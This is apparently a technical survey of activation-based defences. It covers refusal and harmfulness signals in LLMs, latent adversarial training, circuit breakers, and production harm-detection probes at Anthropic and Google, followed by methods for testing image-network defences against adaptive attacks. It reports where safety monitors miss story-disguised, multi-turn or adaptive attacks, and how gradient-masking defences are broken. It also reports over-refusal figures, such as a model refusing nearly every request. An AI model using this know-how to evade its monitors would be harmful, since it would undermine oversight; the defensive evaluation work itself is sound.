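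Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 models with a cleverer control. They took prompts that model A refused and model B answered, or the reverse. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's internal score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. If both scores measure only a shared notion of harm, a score that predicts A's refusals must mispredict B's equally often, so

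$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1 = 0.$$

A score that follows each model's own decision is positive. The median was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the reply opens with a refusal word. The two signals are therefore largely separate, as Zhao and colleagues claimed.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of adversarial prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. One lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, another did the reverse, and the third lowered both. While the model was writing its harmful reply, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the first two types and weakly for the third.

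Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harm too late. A simpler possibility is that a high score shows only that the reply contains harmful text. Activations during a reply also reflect the text already written, and the researchers built this direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. They also measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal's return look stronger. Even so, a monitor that reads the reply can catch cases that look harmless from the prompt alone.

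### Training on perturbed activations

Adversarial training needs a strong attack at every step, and searching for one over discrete text is slow. Latent adversarial training avoids searching over text by perturbing the model's activations instead. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. For a harmful request $x$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful reply $\tilde y$ most likely:

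$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

The trainer then updates the weights to lower $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*), y)$, so that the model gives a refusal $y$ despite $\delta^*$. The researchers perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt tokens. They also kept the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

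The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The attack figures are averages over six tests, one of which used plain harmful requests.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU (general knowledge) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 63.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 63.9% | 1× |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations | 1.8% | 61.3% | 9× |

The last row combines two methods, so it doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations add. On Llama-2-7B, where the researchers also tested perturbed embeddings alone, those cut the average from 15.2% to 1.7%, which left little for the deeper perturbations to improve. The saving in compute is clearer, because an earlier method that trains on adversarial text needed more than 700 times as many passes through the Llama-2 network as the combined method. The combined method also did as well or better on all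 but one measure.

The true success rates may be even lower. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the responses the automatic judge labelled harmful were not actually harmful.

An activation perturbation need not correspond to any prompt that a person could write. The training may therefore use states that never occur, and we cannot infer from its limit $\varepsilon$ which prompts the model can withstand. Later methods choose the perturbation differently. *Beyond Surface Alignment* removes the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random perturbations to selected layers for 20 training steps, then blends the new weights with the old. Random perturbations need no search, but in image networks they were much weaker than attacks.

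### Redirecting harmful internal states

Refusal training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests. Circuit breakers instead aim at the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever the prompt was. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned a model on two sets of text, harmful replies $x_s$ and ordinary conversations $x_r$, while keeping a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

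$$c_s \max\!\big(0,\, \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r \big\| h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \big\|_2.$$

The first term pushes the activations for harmful text to a right angle with their original direction. For example, if the original activations are (3, 4), leaving them unchanged gives a cosine of 1, while changing them to (4, −3) gives a cosine of 0 and no penalty. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

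Across ten tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. The rate for an adversarially trained Mistral model was 31.7%. Conversation quality on Llama barely changed, falling from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

Later tests were less favourable. Zou and colleagues had reported that an attacker who can alter the input embeddings directly succeeds 9.6% of the time on Llama. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with a better version of the same test. Nobody can alter embeddings by typing a prompt, and Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to realistic attacks, but it does show that the harmful behaviour was still in the network.

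Chua and colleagues retested circuit breakers with ordinary text prompts, alongside their own method, HARC. HARC trains the model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

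which is zero once both cosines reach the margin $m$. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The table gives the average success rate over four attacks and the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a set of requests that merely sound dangerous.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
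| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

In a test run by the developers of a competing method, circuit breakers still worked fairly well on Llama but did little on Qwen, though more tuning might improve the Qwen result. RepBend, which also reshapes activations, shows why over-refusal matters, because its Qwen model resisted nearly every attack by refusing nearly every request.

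HARC has the best balance in the table. It used the same training examples as the second row, so the comparison between them is fairly clean, but it also included a term that keeps replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's, which may explain much of its low over-refusal. HARC did worst on prompts that lower both signals, which still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. The method strengthens an existing signal, so it has little to strengthen when both are weak. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically against HARC.

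### Probes in Anthropic's deployed models

A probe reads a model's activations during use without changing the model. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations at a token, using learned weights, to give a score $z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Its probe reads every layer and produces a score at each token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. The training labels apply only to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, so a probe trained to classify every token in it as harmful would learn to flag harmless openings.

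The researchers solved this in two steps. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weighted the training loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If a conversation has two positions with scores of −3 and 2, the second gets 99.3% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting penalises any confident alarm heavily.

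In the full system, the probe runs on every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a small language model. The final score combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. The table compares this system with the company's earlier designs. A serious flaw is a strategy that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
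|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier and cut computation about fortyfold compared with the single classifier. Refusals were slightly more common than with the two previous designs. The 0.05% refusal rate was measured over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since some of the refused queries may have been real attacks. Even at this rate, most alarms are false when real attacks are rarer still.

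The evidence for better robustness is weak. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the system and found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the single classifier's rate, they would have found about two, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, nearly matching the larger classifier. Using fewer layers made it worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because they made different mistakes.

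### Long prompts and Google's Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the standard linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short harmful request surrounded by harmless text. For example, if the ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 and the other 990 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is −0.94, close to the −1 that the harmless text would score alone.

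Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the chance of at least one is about 59%. The probe that the researchers selected is a compromise. A small network processes each token's activations, and the probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest:

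$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned measure of how much that token matters. The table shows the percentage of errors for several monitors. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and all the probes except the fourth saw only shorter text in training.

| Monitor | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
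|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

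Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. When Kramár and colleagues let an automated system try about 2,500 probe designs, it also arrived at probes that rely on the highest score.

Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave fewer errors than using either one alone, although the error bars are wide. These false-alarm rates are much higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, but the two aren't comparable because Anthropic's figure covers all traffic after a second check, while Google tested on coding prompts, which resemble cyberattack requests far more than most traffic does.

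### Unfamiliar wording and newer models

The Gemini probe did worse when the wording changed. When another model disguised harmful requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42%, compared with 21% for Flash. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, twice as many as Flash. The probe did better than Flash on a set of publicly known attacks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

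Mishra and colleagues tested unfamiliar wording more systematically, using 2,248 prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. One monitor was Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues had built from the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests on persuasively worded prompts, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time on one model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

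| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 23% |
| Classifier using only word counts | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method, just before the reply | 44% |

The signal that best represents harm independently of the model's decision is therefore a poor detector. The signal in the last row scores better, but it follows the model's own decision to refuse, and part of its lead comes from the researchers' method of counting refusals by searching replies for set phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Activations at the end of the instruction had one clear advantage. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, the linear probe ranked persuasively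 worded prompts better than the sentence-embedding classifier did in all 15 models.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the methods differ. Mishra and colleagues used activations from one token of the prompt, while Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer throughout the reply, was trained on much more varied data, and is backed by a second classifier.

Developers also replace their models often. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models and used them unchanged on two successors of each. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°, yet the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. This is plausible because the cosine of 35° is 0.82, so most of the signal remains. The threshold was less reliable, since a value chosen on one collection of prompts did not suit another.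 On an independent set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Attackers who know that a defence relies on activations can adapt their attacks to weaken it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of these adaptive attacks.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A monitor can also use sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, so a monitor built on a few of them should be easier to inspect and less likely to learn spurious cues. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the results of earlier direct comparisons with linear probes as mixed.

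*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with linear probes at detecting whether a question can be answered from a given text. On familiar data, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, against 0.9 for the probes. On unfamiliar data, a few features matched the probe, but results varied greatly between datasets. Choosing the right feature in advance is also hard. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a language model ranked features by how relevant their descriptions seemed to a task, and the lowest-ranked feature did best on unfamiliar data.

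*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) seems more favourable. It trained one probe on refusal features and another on raw activations, then tested both on adversarial prompts that the model had answered. The probe trained on raw activations kept labelling these prompts as harmful. The study counts this as a failure because the model had not refused them, but the label would have been correct for a monitor meant to catch harmful requests.

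## Checking that a robustness gain is real

Activation-based defences are easy to overrate because removing, rescaling or randomising activations also alters the gradients that gradient attacks rely on. This often causes gradient masking, in which PGD fails even though nearby images still fool the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions that each defence's designers had set.

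By 2020, nearly every defence paper included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they examined. The designers of those defences had often tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

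### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLU with a function that looks at a whole layer at once, keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

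The function is discontinuous, and its designers said openly that they wanted the jumps to be dense enough to make an attacker's gradient useless.

Suppose a layer outputs 0.9, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.1, that $k$ is 2, and that the next layer weights these values by 1, 2, −3 and 0. The function keeps the two largest values, 0.9 and 0.52, so the result is 1.94. If the third value rises from 0.51 to 0.53, it replaces the second, and the result drops to −0.69. With a ReLU, the same change would only lower the result from 0.41 to 0.35. The gradient at the original values does not reflect the drop, because the function sets the third value to zero there, which makes its gradient zero too.

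The table shows results for a ResNet-18 that keeps 10% of each layer's values, on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255. The third column gives the lowest accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' own tests.

| Training and activation function | Clean | Original tests | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Normal, k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
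| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial, k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's output along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient is correct on each flat stretch but says nothing about the next one. Their attack therefore averages the gradient over many random points near the image:

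$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(x + \delta_i,\, y),$$

where each $\delta_i$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. In the four-value example, the third value beats the second in some of the noisy copies, and in those copies the gradient shows that raising it lowers the result. The average retains that information.

With 20,000 noisy copies per step and 100 steps, the attack computes two million gradients for each image. That takes a lot of compute, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't get credit for making attacks slow.

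The last row of the table shows the worst result, because the defence destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally gives. This probably happened because the attack used in training had the same problem with the gradient, so the network was never trained on the images that actually fool it. Athalye and colleagues had found a similar loss with a defence that recodes each pixel as a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80%, which their attack cut to 30%, well below adversarial training alone.

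Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking by generating adversarial images on other networks and testing them on their own. These images worked less well than direct attacks, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. But transferred attacks are often weak, even between two networks with the same architecture. An attack that queries the defended network itself would have been a much better comparison.

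### Dropping activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning, from Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, makes the gradient random instead of discontinuous. It draws from a layer's activations $r$ times, choosing activation $j$ each time with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

Stochastic activation pruning makes $r$ random draws from a layer's activations, and on each draw it picks activation $j$ with a probability $p_j$ proportional to its size. It sets the activations it never picks to zero and divides the others by their chance of surviving, $1 - (1 - p_j)^r$, so that each keeps the same average value. For activations of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the chances of surviving are 94%, 66% and 27%. The smallest activation is usually set to zero, but when it survives, its value is 3.7 instead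 of 1. A gradient computed on one run of the network may therefore be quite wrong for the next run.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, Dhillon and colleagues reported 76.7% accuracy under an iterative attack, compared with 31.0% for the same ResNet-20 without pruning. These results had two warning signs. First, the undefended network's 31.0% suggests that the attack was weak. It took only four steps, and the normally trained VGG-16 described earlier kept just 2.5% at this budget. Second, images made by attacking the undefended network lowered the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%, while attacking the pruned network directly left it at 76.7%. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random network, which is a fair description of gradient masking.

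The standard way to handle randomness is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random runs at each step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten runs and reported that accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation size of about 4/255 and to zero at about 8/255.

However, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that the copy of the defence they tested was faulty and weaker than the original, and that their attack does not work on a correct version. A different attack still cut accuracy to 0.1%. It uses backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the defended network unchanged but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The conclusion that the defence fails was still correct, but for two years the evidence for it came from an attack on a faulty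 copy. Anyone trying to break a defence should first check that their copy reproduces the published results.

Bai and colleagues later retrained both defences on a ResNet-18. Under 20 steps of PGD, k-winners-take-all scored 50.7% and stochastic pruning 46.4%, which looks competitive with adversarial training. Attacks that averaged over the discontinuities or the randomness reduced these scores to 16.7% and 20.0%. The 16.7% for k-winners-take-all is much higher than the 0.16% above, perhaps because this version kept 20% of the values in each layer instead of 10%, or because the attack was weaker.

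In the same comparison, Bai and colleagues' own method, CAS, scored 48.9% under PGD but 53.2% and 56.5% under the two averaging attacks. CAS does not depend on randomness, and they present these scores as evidence of that. But a supposedly stronger attack that does worse than a simple one is probably the wrong attack for that defence. Yan and colleagues later found a better attack, which targets the auxiliary classifier.

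### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one with full access;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

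None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. For example, with no limit on how much the image can change, an attacker can replace it with a picture of something else, so the attack should always succeed.

The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, use defences that inject random noise into the network to show that it isn't sufficient. CAS is another example. Its accuracy under PGD fell smoothly from 79.2% at 2/255 to 2.5% at 32/255, and Bai and colleagues concluded that masked gradients were not responsible for its robustness. The smooth fall shows that the gradient carries some information, but a gradient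 that misses the module's weakest point can still produce the same curve.

### Testing a defence step by step

The evaluation starts with a precise claim, such as "60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 against an attacker with full access". If the defence uses randomness, this attacker knows how it makes random choices but can't know their outcomes in advance.

The next step is to attack every component that affects the network's output. If the defence adds a module, the gradient should pass through it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence where possible, and also looking for a single part whose failure would make the rest fail. For a module that reads or rescales activations, at least three attacks are worth running: one on the final output, one on the module's own prediction if it makes one, and one that generates images with the module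 switched off and then tests them on the complete network. The third often needs no new code.

AutoAttack is a good baseline because its settings are fixed. The maintainers of RobustBench restrict their leaderboard to defences that AutoAttack can test reasonably well, so they exclude networks that have random steps, contain an optimisation loop, or have gradients that are generally zero. Stochastic pruning is excluded because it is random. K-winners-take-all seems to be allowed because it is deterministic and its gradient is rarely zero, even though that gradient is useless to an attacker. The maintainers also invite others to submit adaptive attacks, and they record the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

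Designing the adaptive attack is the hardest part, and Tramèr and colleagues say that nobody can automate it. They advise starting with plain gradient descent on a simple loss and adding complications only if it fails. For a defence that looks for unusual activations, a natural choice is to imitate those of an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \big\| h(x + \delta) - h(x_t) \big\|_2^2.$$

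Here $h$ can be any layer's activations or the logits. Tramèr and colleagues used the logits to attack a detector with a claimed detection rate of 71%. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught at most 17% of the images. The detector caught none once the attack also averaged over its random noise. They expect the attack to be harder against an adversarially trained network, whose activations are more difficult to steer.

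The attack also needs enough steps to converge, which can be checked by doubling the number of steps, with several random starts, until accuracy stops falling. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeated starts alone can often lower the accuracy of k-winners-take-all by ten percentage points or more. The perturbation budget should also grow until accuracy reaches zero, since a curve that levels off above zero means that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

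Attacks that don't use gradients help check whether a robustness gain is real. Square Attack is one, and others use only the predicted label. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including k-winners-take-all, by training a stand-in network to copy each defence, using labels obtained by querying it, and then attacking the stand-in. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. *Auto-ART*, a testing tool from 2026, automates part of the comparison by screening for a gap of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without full access. It also repeats the tests in other norms, because a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks may be much weaker against $\ell_2$ ones.

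A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 images, and 25 of these are the same images, either attack alone gives 60% robust accuracy. But an attacker who can try both fools the network on 55 images, so robust accuracy is really 45%.

Finally, a robustness figure means little without the accuracy on clean images. K-winners-take-all, which was later broken, lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points in the adversarially trained network above. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with normally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy. The exception is CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where some robust networks come close to the normally trained reference.

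### When PGD and AutoAttack disagree

AutoAttack nearly always gives a lower score than PGD, so a gap between the two is normal. A defence's gain is suspicious when it is large under PGD but small under AutoAttack.

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the right class. Suppose the network gives the right class 40% on one altered image and spreads the other 60% evenly over nine wrong classes. On another, it gives the right class 45% and a single wrong class 50%. The loss is 0.92 for the first image and 0.80 for the second, so PGD selects the first, although only the second fools the network. A defence that pushes attacks toward the first kind of image will look robust under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its highest value can end on an image that the network classifies correctly.

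A3 gained 9.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.0 under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* also gives results for plain adversarial training on two sizes of network. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet with about four times as many weights added 2.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.9 under AutoAttack, so that gain doesn't come from PGD missing adversarial examples. The AutoAttack gain is the safer estimate in both cases, though it can also be too high, as it was for Kulkarni and Weng's defence without noise.

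### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to judge a network's reliability from its activations without attacking it at all. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), by analogy with software testing. A test that never runs a line of code can't reveal a bug in that line, so programmers measure the share of lines that their tests run. This doesn't work for neural networks, since a single image runs almost all of the code. Pei and colleagues instead counted the neurons that at least one test input activates:

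$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose activation exceeds } t \text{ for some test input}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made several similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors. The disagreements were evidence of errors regardless of coverage, so these results don't show whether coverage indicates robustness.

Full neuron coverage may not expose a network's errors, as the earlier two-neuron network shows. The input (0.6, 0.3) turns on only $h_1$, and (0.4, 0.8) turns on only $h_2$. Together, these two tests reach 100% coverage, but neither exposes the error at (0.7, 0.4), which requires both neurons to be on. Coverage counts neurons one at a time, while the network's formula depends on the whole activation pattern. Coverage also doesn't measure how close an input is to turning another neuron on or off.

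Larger studies reached the same conclusion. Dong, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test inputs with and without a reward for coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected errors, less natural images and predictions biased toward certain classes. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that attacked images activated rarely used channels more often in normally trained networks. A tester can therefore raise coverage by adding unnatural images. High coverage describes the test set, so it would be a mistake to report it as a property of the network.

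### How large the gains are

The ten RobustBench networks that *Auto-ART* uses for CIFAR-10 range from 43.2% to 70.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The activation modules described earlier typically raise robust accuracy by up to about four points, so most of that range comes from other factors.

A larger network can also improve robustness. Switching from the ResNet-18 to the WideResNet added 3.9 points, more than A3 added to the ResNet-18, but the WideResNet needs twelve times as much computation per image. A3 also raised the WideResNet from 48.2% to 51.6%, so the two gains can add up.

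Better training data can also raise robustness. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.7% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) by using a better image generator to produce extra training pictures. This was 4.6 points above the previous best result without outside photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of data. By balancing these better, they narrowly passed the previous record with about 20% less training computation, and a separate, much larger network reached 73.7%. Their projections level off near 90%, and scaling alone would be an impractical way to close the gap. People also seem to reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some attacks within the budget change what the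 picture shows.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), an activation method, set the next record. It takes a finished, adversarially trained network and replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, which removes many of the small variations that an attack uses. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet result is close to the 62.3% of the Swin-L transformer mentioned at the start. Newer entries may have since passed the CIFAR-10 result.

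These are useful gains over very strong networks, and they required no retraining. But an activation held at its average passes back no gradient, so it is most important to test this kind of defence with an attack that replaces the held activation with a smooth approximation.

Differences of a percentage point or less can be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. Testing both networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but retraining from new starting weights can still change the result. A gain of 0.5 points from one training run is therefore weak evidence of better robustness, whichever attack is used to measure it.

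### Checklist

- State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows.
- Attack the complete system, then any added module by itself, then the network with the module off.
- Run AutoAttack, and average over random runs if the defence is random.
- Write at least one attack for this defence in particular, and describe the attempts that failed.
- Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and raise the budget until it reaches zero.
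- Run attacks that query the defended network without using its gradient.
- Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.
- Report clean accuracy, and compare with a baseline of the same size, data and training time over several runs.
- Release the code and the trained network.
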